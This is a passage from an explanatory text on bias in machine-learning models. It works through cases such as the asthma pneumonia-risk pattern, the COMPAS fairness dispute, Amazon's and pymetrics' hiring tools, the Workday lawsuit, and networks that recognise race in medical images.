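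The project needed to estimate how likely a patient was to die without hospital care, but its records showed only how often patients died after the care they had received. Suppose that 20% of asthma patients would die if they stayed at home, and intensive care reduces this to 5%. A model trained on the records would predict a 5% risk, and a doctor who relied on it might send a patient home, where the risk is 20%.

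As with chest drains, a test at another hospital would probably have missed the mistake, because doctors elsewhere also give asthma patients extra care. The pattern would have kept predicting deaths correctly until someone used it to withhold the treatment that caused it. A model's suitability therefore depends on the decision it informs. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls a model with the asthma pattern good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to predict what will happen under normal care.

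The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern, since the networks were trained on the same data. They knew several ways to correct that pattern, but they worried that the networks might contain similar ones that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive especially intensive care and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients because they could check the model, even though it was less accurate.

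Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a model that was both readable and accurate. It calculates a patient's risk as a sum:

log-odds of death = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each xⱼ is one feature, such as age or body temperature. Each function fⱼ is a curve showing how that feature raises or lowers the risk, and it can take almost any shape the data support. The last sum covers a few pairs of features that matter in combination, such as age and cancer. Because the model adds these contributions, a doctor can look at each graph separately and see how the model uses that feature.

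The dataset had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. On held-out patients, the readable model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the readable model performed roughly as well as they did. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that the old rule-based system had not learned any rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the project had no warning of these patterns.

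The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they treat this as a question to investigate. The model's graphs show an association, not its cause. Other graphs also reflected doctors' decisions. The model predicted a lower risk for patients if nobody had measured their blood urea nitrogen, an indicator of kidney function, probably because doctors tended not to order the test for people who looked healthy. A readable model makes such patterns visible, but someone with medical knowledge still has to recognise which ones would be dangerous, and can then edit them out.

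### COMPAS and two standards of fairness

Labels cause a similar problem in courts, where the dispute over how to measure bias became famous. COMPAS, a commercial tool developed by the company Northpointe, estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the software gives them a score from 1 to 10. Northpointe describes scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

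In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened to them over the next two years. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted a defendant as having reoffended if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, and treated a medium or high score as a prediction that this would happen. The main comparison covered 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

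| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that the last row was the right test. It argued that a medium or high score meant about the same chance of a new arrest for Black and white defendants, so a judge had no reason to interpret the score differently by race. ProPublica answered that this was the view of the judges who used the product, and that things looked very different to people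 it had wrongly classified as future criminals.

The two sides were using different definitions of fairness. The statistician Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets them out together with a related one:

- Calibration: among people with any given score, the share who reoffend is the same in each group.
- Predictive parity: among everyone above the cutoff, the share who reoffend is the same in each group.
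- Error rate balance: among people who do not reoffend, the share above the cutoff is the same in each group, and among people who do, the share below it is the same.

She found that COMPAS approximately met the first two standards for Black and white defendants, but not the third. She also proved that a tool cannot meet both of the last two when the groups have different rates of reoffending, unless it makes no mistakes. The proof follows from an equation that connects four quantities:

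FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags as risky. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. Predictive parity means that PPV is equal across groups. If TPR is also equal, groups with different values of p must have different FPRs.

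Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and a TPR of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.4.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders whom the tool flags (60%) | 300 | 240 |
| All people whom the tool flags | 500 | 400 |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 200 | 160 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
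| False positive rate | 40% | 27% |

In both groups, 60% of the people the tool flags reoffend. The group with the higher reoffending rate has more flagged people and fewer who don't reoffend, so its members who don't reoffend are more likely to be wrongly flagged.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability, without any cutoff. If such scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate p. Let a be the average score of people who reoffend and b the average score of people who do not, and suppose that a and b are each the same in both groups. Then

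p = pa + (1 − p)b, and therefore p(1 − a) = (1 − p)b.

Two groups with different base rates can both satisfy this only if a = 1 and b = 0, so the scores are always right. The researchers also proved that the three conditions can nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to human judges who estimate probabilities as well as to software.

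ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's defence can therefore both be correct. The proofs do not establish which standard a court should prefer, or that the whole gap in Broward County was unavoidable. If PPV and TPR were 60% for everyone, the county's base rates would give false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual gap was wider, 45% against 23%, partly because COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest but only 52% of the white ones.

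A court could narrow the gap in false positive rates, but every method has a drawback. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping PPV equal, would give low scores to about 70% of the Black defendants who were later arrested again. Using a different cutoff for each race would avoid this, but a "high risk" rating would then mean something different for each group. She thinks unequal PPV may sometimes be the better choice. The choice depends largely on what follows a high score, because a false alarm that leads to jail does far more harm than one that leads to an offer of support.

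COMPAS failed Northpointe's own standard when ProPublica compared men with women. Of the women with high scores, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. A judge who read scores the same way for both sexes would therefore overestimate women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its two-year dataset. The mistake raised the overall rate of reoffending to 45.1%, when it should have been 36.2%. The base rates and PPVs in the table are therefore too high. The false positive and false negative rates changed little, so ProPublica's central finding still holds.

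Violence is harder to predict because it is rarer. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) reports that 47% of the Broward County defendants whom COMPAS flagged for violence were later arrested for a violent offence, compared with 17.3% of all defendants in the data. If the score separated people equally well in a place where the overall rate was 3%, only 12% of flagged defendants would later be arrested for a violent offence. A court that detained everyone flagged there would lock up between eight and nine people for each violent offence it prevented.

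### Arrests as a measure of crime

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute used new arrests to measure reoffending, but many crimes go unsolved. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Some people recorded as not reoffending therefore probably did reoffend without being caught.

This would matter less if police caught the same share of offenders in every group. Suppose 60% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest five-sixths of the reoffenders in one group and two-thirds in the other. The recorded base rates would be 50% and 40%, as in the worked example, although both groups reoffended at the same rate. A tool with equal PPV for arrests would look fair by Northpointe's standard, but flagged people in the less heavily policed group would be more likely to have reoffended than the records suggest.

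Some evidence suggests that arrest rates differ in this way. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle which found that Black people who delivered drugs were more likely to be arrested than white people who did, because police concentrated on certain areas. Another study measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after allowing for how fast people drove. Neither study shows how large the distortion is in Broward County. It could differ between types of crime, and victims report some offences far more consistently than others.

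When labels are biased, giving a model more information can make it worse. Imagine two neighbourhoods in which half the people have an 80% chance of offending in any given year and the other half a 20% chance. In the first neighbourhood police arrest 80% of offenders, and in the second only 20%. Now compare two people who had no arrest last year:

| | Heavily policed neighbourhood | Lightly policed neighbourhood |
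|---|---|---|
| Chance of offending this year | 38% | 48% |
| Chance of an arrest this year | 30% | 10% |

Of two people with clean records, the one in the heavily policed neighbourhood is less likely to offend, because an offender there would probably have been caught already. Yet that person is three times as likely to be arrested. A model trained on arrests would therefore gain accuracy by using the neighbourhood, but it would rank the person who is less likely to offend as the higher risk.

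Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a general version of this. Under a simplifying assumption about the form of the model, developers should leave out a feature if, after adjusting for the other features, its correlations with the label and with the true outcome have opposite signs. Nobody can measure the correlation with the true outcome without data on that outcome. When the researchers studied 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county, they had to simulate who would go on to offend, under different assumptions about how crime varied by neighbourhood. A developer can work out what each assumption implies, but cannot tell from arrest records alone whether it is true.

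### Knee pain that doctors' grades missed

Sometimes researchers can replace a doubtful label with a better one. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients, even when doctors grade the damage on their X-rays as equally severe. One explanation is that the extra pain has causes outside the knee, such as stress. Another is that the standard grading system, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations, misses some of the damage.

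Researchers trained a network to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain patients reported. A network trained to copy doctors' grades would have missed whatever the grades missed. They used 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people for training and development, and tested the network on 11,320 X-rays from another 1,295 people. They then measured how much of the gap in pain remained between patients with equally severe disease, judging severity first by the doctors' grades and then by the network's predictions.

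| Groups compared | Share of the pain gap explained by doctors' grades | Share explained by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

Before any adjustment, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average. Adjusting for the doctors' grades reduced the difference to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's predictions reduced it to 6.1. The X-rays therefore appear to contain signs of painful damage that the standard grades leave out, and these signs are more common in Black patients. As in the cases of rulers and hospital markers, the network found a pattern its makers did not know about, but this one seems to be a medical discovery.

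Patients' reports are an imperfect label because stress can affect how much pain a person feels. But the network's only input was the knee X-ray, so it could learn about stress only if the X-ray carried some trace of it. A shortcut is a more serious worry. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, whose images other networks used to "predict" whether people avoided beer or refried beans. A network that could recognise a patient's race or clinic might estimate pain from that alone. Its predictions would then account for much of the racial gap without the network detecting any damage.

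The network's predictions were still related to pain after the researchers adjusted for race, income and education, and within each group the network predicted pain better than the doctors' grades did. The researchers also found no evidence that it relied on marks in the images or on signs of a particular clinic. These checks make a pure shortcut unlikely, though success on X-rays from an unrelated group of hospitals would be stronger evidence.

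The choice of patients mattered as well as the choice of label. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the doctors' grades did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients explained 4.9 times as much on average.

Better measurement could affect treatment, because surgeons are more likely to replace a knee if the X-ray shows severe damage. The researchers compared two eligibility rules that both required severe pain and classified the same number of knees as severely damaged. Among Black patients, 11% of knees qualified under the rule based on doctors' grades and 22% under the rule based on the network's predictions. The study did not follow anyone who had surgery because of the network, so it is unknown whether the additional patients would benefit. The best predictions explained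 only about 16% of the variation in pain between patients, and the researchers could not identify which features of the knee the network used.

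## Inputs that stand in for race or gender

A developer who deletes the gender column to keep a model from treating women unfairly usually leaves the same information in other columns. Matthews (2019), in *Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls*, notes that a zip code can stand in for race, that magazine subscriptions can stand in for race or gender, and that mentioning softball, basketball, polo or sailing on a résumé can hint at an applicant's gender, race and class. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding. Several inputs each carry part of the same information, so deleting one does not remove that information from the data.

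Weak clues add up quickly. Suppose half of all applicants are women, and a résumé has five features that are each twice as common among women as among men. If the features are independent within each sex, the even odds double five times:

odds that the applicant is a woman = 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1

That is a probability of 32/33, or about 97%, although any one of the features alone would give only 67%. If a developer deleted two of the features, the other three would still give odds of 8 to 1, or 89%.

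If each of the five features appeared on 40% of women's résumés and 20% of men's, only about 1% of women's résumés would have all five, and the best guess of gender from these features would be right for about 70% of applicants. With fifty such features, it would be right for about 94%. Real résumés, including those that chatbots write, can contain many more signals, but the signals overlap. Someone who went to a women's college is also more likely to mention a women's club, so the club adds little information once the model has the college.

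A model can learn gender bias without inferring anyone's gender. If women in the data received fewer positive labels than equally qualified men, features that are common among women will tend to get negative weights. Deleting the gender column makes this bias harder to detect. That is one reason Caruana, whose advice Matthews reports, prefers to keep protected attributes during training and remove what the model learned from them afterwards.

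### A medical school that copied its selectors

One of the earliest known cases involved no machine learning. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, describes a computer program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, developed it to reduce the work of choosing which applicants to interview, and the school hoped it would also make the choices more consistent. The program imitated how staff chose applicants. By 1979, after many modifications, its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's grades, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

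The national application form did not ask about race, so the program used the applicant's surname and place of birth instead. Women and applicants from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. The editorial stresses that the program reflected a bias already present in the staff's decisions rather than adding a new one. The school had judged the program by how well it agreed with the panel, so a program that left out the panel's prejudice would have scored worse.

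The discrimination became known because people knew what the program contained. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported it to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act. Many of their colleagues did not know how the program worked, and the commission criticised those who did for not reporting the bias. According to Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988), the record of a parliamentary answer, the commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted the findings and changed its procedures.

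As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been refused an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school made offers to about 70% of the applicants it interviewed. At that rate, up to about 40 people a year would have lost a place. The editorial doesn't divide the 60 between sex and race. The school later offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected.

St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. But the share of minority students means little without the share among applicants, which nobody had recorded. The commission therefore recommended adding a question about racial origin to the application form. The program had used race even though the form didn't ask about it, and the missing data made the discrimination harder to measure.

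### Amazon's résumé model

Amazon's hiring tool is better known, but its documentation is weaker. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, relied on five people familiar with the project. It says a team at Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (Recruiter, 2018) adds that the team trained the models on résumés submitted over ten years, most of them from men.

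By 2015 Amazon's specialists had noticed that its AI recruiting tool was not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. According to Super Punch's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a blog post with extracts from a Reuters report, the tool lowered the rating of résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and of graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

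The verbs are more troubling because a reviewer looking for signs of gender would probably notice "women's", but few would think to check "executed". Amazon edited the programs to treat the terms it had found as neutral, but could not be sure that they would not discriminate in other ways. It had abandoned the tool by early 2017, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*.

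Bias may not have been the only reason Amazon shut the project down. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), another version of the Reuters report, notes that the technology was returning results almost at random by then. That would have been a reason to abandon it even without the bias.

Amazon has not published the models or the data, so outsiders cannot tell how large the penalty for "women's" was, how the specialists discovered it, or whether it kept anyone from being hired. The story is good evidence that a model picked up gendered words, but it doesn't show how much harm this did, if any.

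### The four-fifths rule

Measuring harm in hiring usually begins with outcomes, and requires no knowledge of how the model works. American law treats a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately excludes a protected group as possible discrimination, even if nobody intended it. Lawyers call this disparate impact or adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, uses the impact ratio:

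impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is large enough to matter. The difference must also be too large to put down to chance. If s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate for both groups together, the test calculates

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

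and counts the difference as significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction. Suppose an employer selects 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.75. With 200 applicants in each group, z is 3.0, so the employer has a case to answer. With 30 in each group, z is only 1.2, and the same ratio could easily be an accident.

A ratio below the threshold can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. The selection method may serve a real business need that a less discriminatory method would not meet. A ratio above the threshold doesn't prove fairness either, and the ratio can depend heavily on which applicants are counted together.

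### Three million people playing games

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about hiring models in use. Its data came from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for large employers and, under the data agreement, could not edit or veto the research. The data covered 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

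The models judged applicants by how they played 12 or 16 online games, not by their résumés. The games were designed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from people picked at random from its database. The model then gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 meant "recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications scored too low to be recommended. The researchers treat these as rejections, because an employer with about 2,400 applications for a position is unlikely to look at them all.

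Names, colleges and clubs played no part in the scores, and pymetrics also tried to remove bias from every model it built. Outside researchers funded by the company inspected seven models and confirmed that the training process was constrained to avoid adverse impact. When the company's own researchers pooled all the applications, they found no differences large enough to attract scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from pooled data. The ratio of Black to white selection rates was 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

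They then tested each position separately, since the EEOC's guidelines apply to individual jobs. They included a position only if enough applicants had reported their race.

| Applicants | Recommended overall | Ratio to white rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
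| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The last column corrects for the number of tests. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some large differences by chance, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. After this correction, 82 positions, or 10.6% of those tested, still showed adverse impact on Black applicants. Chance is unlikely to explain more than a handful of them.

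Pooling the positions hid the problem because their different patterns offset each other. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose the tool recommends 60% of white applicants for both kinds of job, and 70% of Black applicants for the warehouse but only 40% for finance. If equal numbers apply to each, the pooled ratio of Black to white recommendation rates is 55/60, or 0.92, while the ratio in finance is 40/60, or 0.67.

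This also affects regulation. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias, but the official example of how to calculate impact ratios appears to combine data from different positions and even different employers. A vendor like pymetrics could pass an audit that combines data this way.

The flagged positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, though they made up a far smaller share of all positions. This may be partly because a difference of a given size is more likely to be statistically significant when more people apply. If Black and Asian applicants to the flagged positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed the first stage.

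### What the selection rates cannot show

Adverse impact can be measured without knowing which feature caused it. The pymetrics models learned to recognise people who resembled current employees. If a company's workforce had a different racial mix from the database, any aspect of play that varied even slightly by race could have helped the model, just as words typical of men's résumés did at Amazon. But the games may also have measured a skill that the job required and that was unequally distributed among applicants. The researchers could not check how well the scores predicted job performance, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

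The study also does not establish why pymetrics' efforts to remove bias failed in so many positions. One possibility is that the company equalised selection rates among the people it used to develop each model, but the people who later applied for the job were different. A model can meet a fairness constraint on one set of people and violate it on another, for the same reason that a model relying on a shortcut can do well on test data from the same source as its training data and fail on data from elsewhere.

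Race was missing for 59.8% of applicants, partly because employers could decide whether pymetrics collected it. The researchers expect their count of affected applicants and positions to be too low because they could not count people who left the question blank and had to exclude positions with fewer than 30 applicants who reported their race. That is probably right for the totals, but the selection rates could be wrong in either direction if applicants who reported their race played the games differently from those who didn't.

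One vendor's models may also reject the same person repeatedly. Applicants played the games once, and pymetrics reused the results for any other application within 330 days. Different companies sometimes used the same model. If the decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four. The actual figure was 10%. The researchers also calculated a baseline from each position's own rejection rate, and repeated rejection was more common than this baseline at every number of applications they studied.

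For comparison, the researchers used an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, repeated rejection was no more common than it would be if the companies decided independently. The comparison is limited because the economists designed the applications to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would be rejected everywhere even if every employer used its own method. Without a measure of ability, the researchers cannot tell how much of the repeated rejection came from employers sharing a vendor.

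Most people could have avoided repeated rejection by applying more widely. When pymetrics ran 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, each of the 939 people with results received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people who applied only to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had chosen would need 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

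### Inferring race or fitting a better curve

A more accurate model can widen the gap between groups without using a stand-in for race. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) examined this in American mortgages. Its main finding, as Gao, Jiang and Yan summarise it in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), is that machine learning can predict more accurately in credit markets while increasing disparities between racial groups, because the gains from better prediction are uneven.

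This could happen in two ways. The model might combine inputs to infer a borrower's race and use it to predict default, or it might simply capture the relationship between the permitted inputs and default more accurately. Suppose 12% of low-income borrowers default, compared with 3% of middle-income borrowers and 2% of high-income borrowers. A simple model that fits a straight line to these figures would predict about 10.7%, 5.7% and 0.7%. A more flexible model could match all three rates. Its predictions would be higher for low-income borrowers and lower for middle-income borrowers, so a racial group with more low-income members would face higher predicted risk on average even if the model could not infer race at all.

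Fuster and colleagues concluded that the model's flexibility was the main cause of the wider disparities in their data. Removing every stand-in for race would therefore have left most of the increase in place. Whether lenders should accept that increase depends partly on why the groups' incomes differ.

The Apple Card dispute shows how hard it is to recognise this kind of bias from individual cases. In 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that his credit limit on the card was 20 times his wife's, and other couples reported similar differences. New York's financial regulator investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, and reported in 2021 that it found no unlawful discrimination against women.

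Comparing one couple's credit limits is a poor way to isolate the effect of gender. Two people who share a home and a bank account may still have different incomes, debts and credit histories, so their limits could differ for many reasons besides gender. The bank's statement that it did not use gender does not rule out gender bias either, because other inputs can carry the same information. A more useful test compares many women and men with similar credit records.

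### The Workday lawsuit

American courts are now considering who is responsible if hiring software discriminates. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's tools and was rejected for all of them, in some cases allegedly within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, which the plaintiffs argue could have revealed his race. They also allege that Workday trains its tools on data about employers' existing workers, which Workday disputes.

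Workday's main defence has been that its customers make the hiring decisions. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on a theory of disparate impact but rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not recruit candidates. But the court said Workday might be the employers' agent if they had given it part of their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants.

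In May 2025, Lin preliminarily allowed people aged 40 or over to join a collective age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for this step a low bar. In March 2026, she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not cover job applicants, as HR Dive reported.

Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin extended the case on 22 June 2026, mostly refusing to dismiss the plaintiffs' latest amendments. Workday must face claims under California's anti-discrimination law even from applicants outside the state, because it allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. It must also face a claim that its software can screen out people with disabilities by using "proxy indicators", such as gaps in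 employment. Workday calls the claims false and says that its technology assesses only qualifications and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups.

Lin found only that the new allegations about proxies fell within the permission she had earlier given one plaintiff to improve her disability claim, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She did not find that the software uses employment gaps or signs of medical leave. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add it. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

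On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them sue on behalf of a much larger class. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday contends that for most of these people there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. The three features at issue came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on.

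Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and lack of response from the 112 employers that used a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that did not. This comparison could be useful only if it included selection rates. The plaintiffs cite figures of more than 356 million applications through Workday's system in 2024 and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Since most applications fail anyway, a list of rejections from both kinds of employer is little help in judging whether the features changed anyone's chances.

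The plaintiffs cannot get Workday's bias-testing data, the evidence that would help most. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney–client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had selected them and used the results, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. No court has yet found that the software discriminates. Lin will hear arguments on the class and the age collective on 9 March 2027.

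## Race and sex in medical images

Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that neural networks can identify it accurately from chest X-rays, CT scans and several other kinds of image. A diagnostic model might therefore use race as a shortcut without anyone noticing. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the same study, warned that if a model misclassified every Black patient because of this ability, radiologists would be unable to tell from the same images.

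The networks predict patients' self-reported race. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal category, and note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. The networks use something in the data that correlates with this category, which could be a physical difference, an effect of living conditions or a difference in how hospital staff took the image.

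### Networks that recognise race

The researchers trained a separate network on each of several American image collections. The table shows how well each network recognised Black patients in held-out images from its own collection.

| Images | Patients | Black patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 53,073 | 17% | 0.98 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert (Stanford) | 65,400 | 5% | 0.98 |
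| Chest X-rays, Emory (Atlanta) | 90,518 | 47% | 0.99 |
| Chest CT, National Lung Screening Trial | 512 | 47% | 0.96 |
| Mammograms, Emory | 27,160 | 50% | 0.81 |
| Neck X-rays, Emory | 997 | 25% | 0.91–0.92 |
| Hand X-rays, Digital Hand Atlas | 691 | 48% | 0.87–0.91 |

The chest networks also worked well on X-rays from other hospitals. When the researchers trained a network on one of the three X-ray collections and tested it on another, the AUC was 0.96 to 0.98 for Black patients, 0.95 to 0.98 for white patients and 0.91 to 0.97 for Asian patients. The CT network had an AUC of 0.87 on scans from Emory and 0.90 on scans from Stanford. The study left out Hispanic patients because the collections recorded them differently, and it left out groups such as Native Americans because they had too few patients.

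An earlier study of 1,296 patients by Jabbour and colleagues reported an AUC of only 0.66 for predicting race. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the training method may explain the difference, because the earlier team trained only the final layers of their network on those patients.

Gichoya and colleagues then tested several explanations, either by trying to predict race from the suspected clue alone or by removing the clue from the images and checking whether the network could still predict race.

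| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Use only body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Use only density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease | Use only the diagnostic labels | 0.52–0.61 |
| Disease | Use only images labelled as showing no disease | 0.91–0.95 |
| Bone density | Remove the brightest parts of the image | 0.94–0.96 |
| A combination | Use age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

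Damaging the images had surprisingly little effect on the networks' performance. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels and was still better than chance at 4 by 4. It fell to between 0.74 and 0.80 with added noise, and to between 0.64 and 0.72 with blurring. When the researchers filtered out the broad shapes and kept only fine detail, the networks still worked on images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays.

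The signal had no clear location either. With only one-ninth of a chest X-ray, networks usually did almost as well as with the whole image. They could use either the lungs or the area outside them, though they did better with the area outside and best with both. When the researchers covered the regions that saliency maps highlighted, the AUC stayed at 0.67 or higher.

These tests show that none of the listed clues is enough by itself, but they don't rule out a combination of many weak clues, which Gichoya and colleagues accept could be partly responsible. The bone test is also imperfect, because the researchers couldn't check whether some bone remained visible after they removed the brightest parts. Disease may also contribute. When they trained a network on data in which disease was equally distributed, the AUC was only 0.75. A smaller training set could cause such a drop, but so could the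 loss of a useful clue.

### Exposure, posture and shades of grey

*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) linked part of the signal to how staff take the images, especially the exposure and the view position. The beam in a standard chest X-ray passes through the patient from back to front, but with a portable bedside machine it usually passes from front to back, which changes how the heart, shoulders and collarbones appear. Correcting for such factors reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of a model to call ill patients healthy more often in some groups than in others. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the suspected cause changed the errors.

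Gichoya and colleagues had largely dismissed this explanation. They argued that two of their collections came from hospitals that imaged all patients in the same places and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". Networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital site also recognised race. But one hospital can take bedside images of one group more often than of another, and the Boston collection has this imbalance. The ratio of White to Black patients is higher among its bedside images than among its standard ones.

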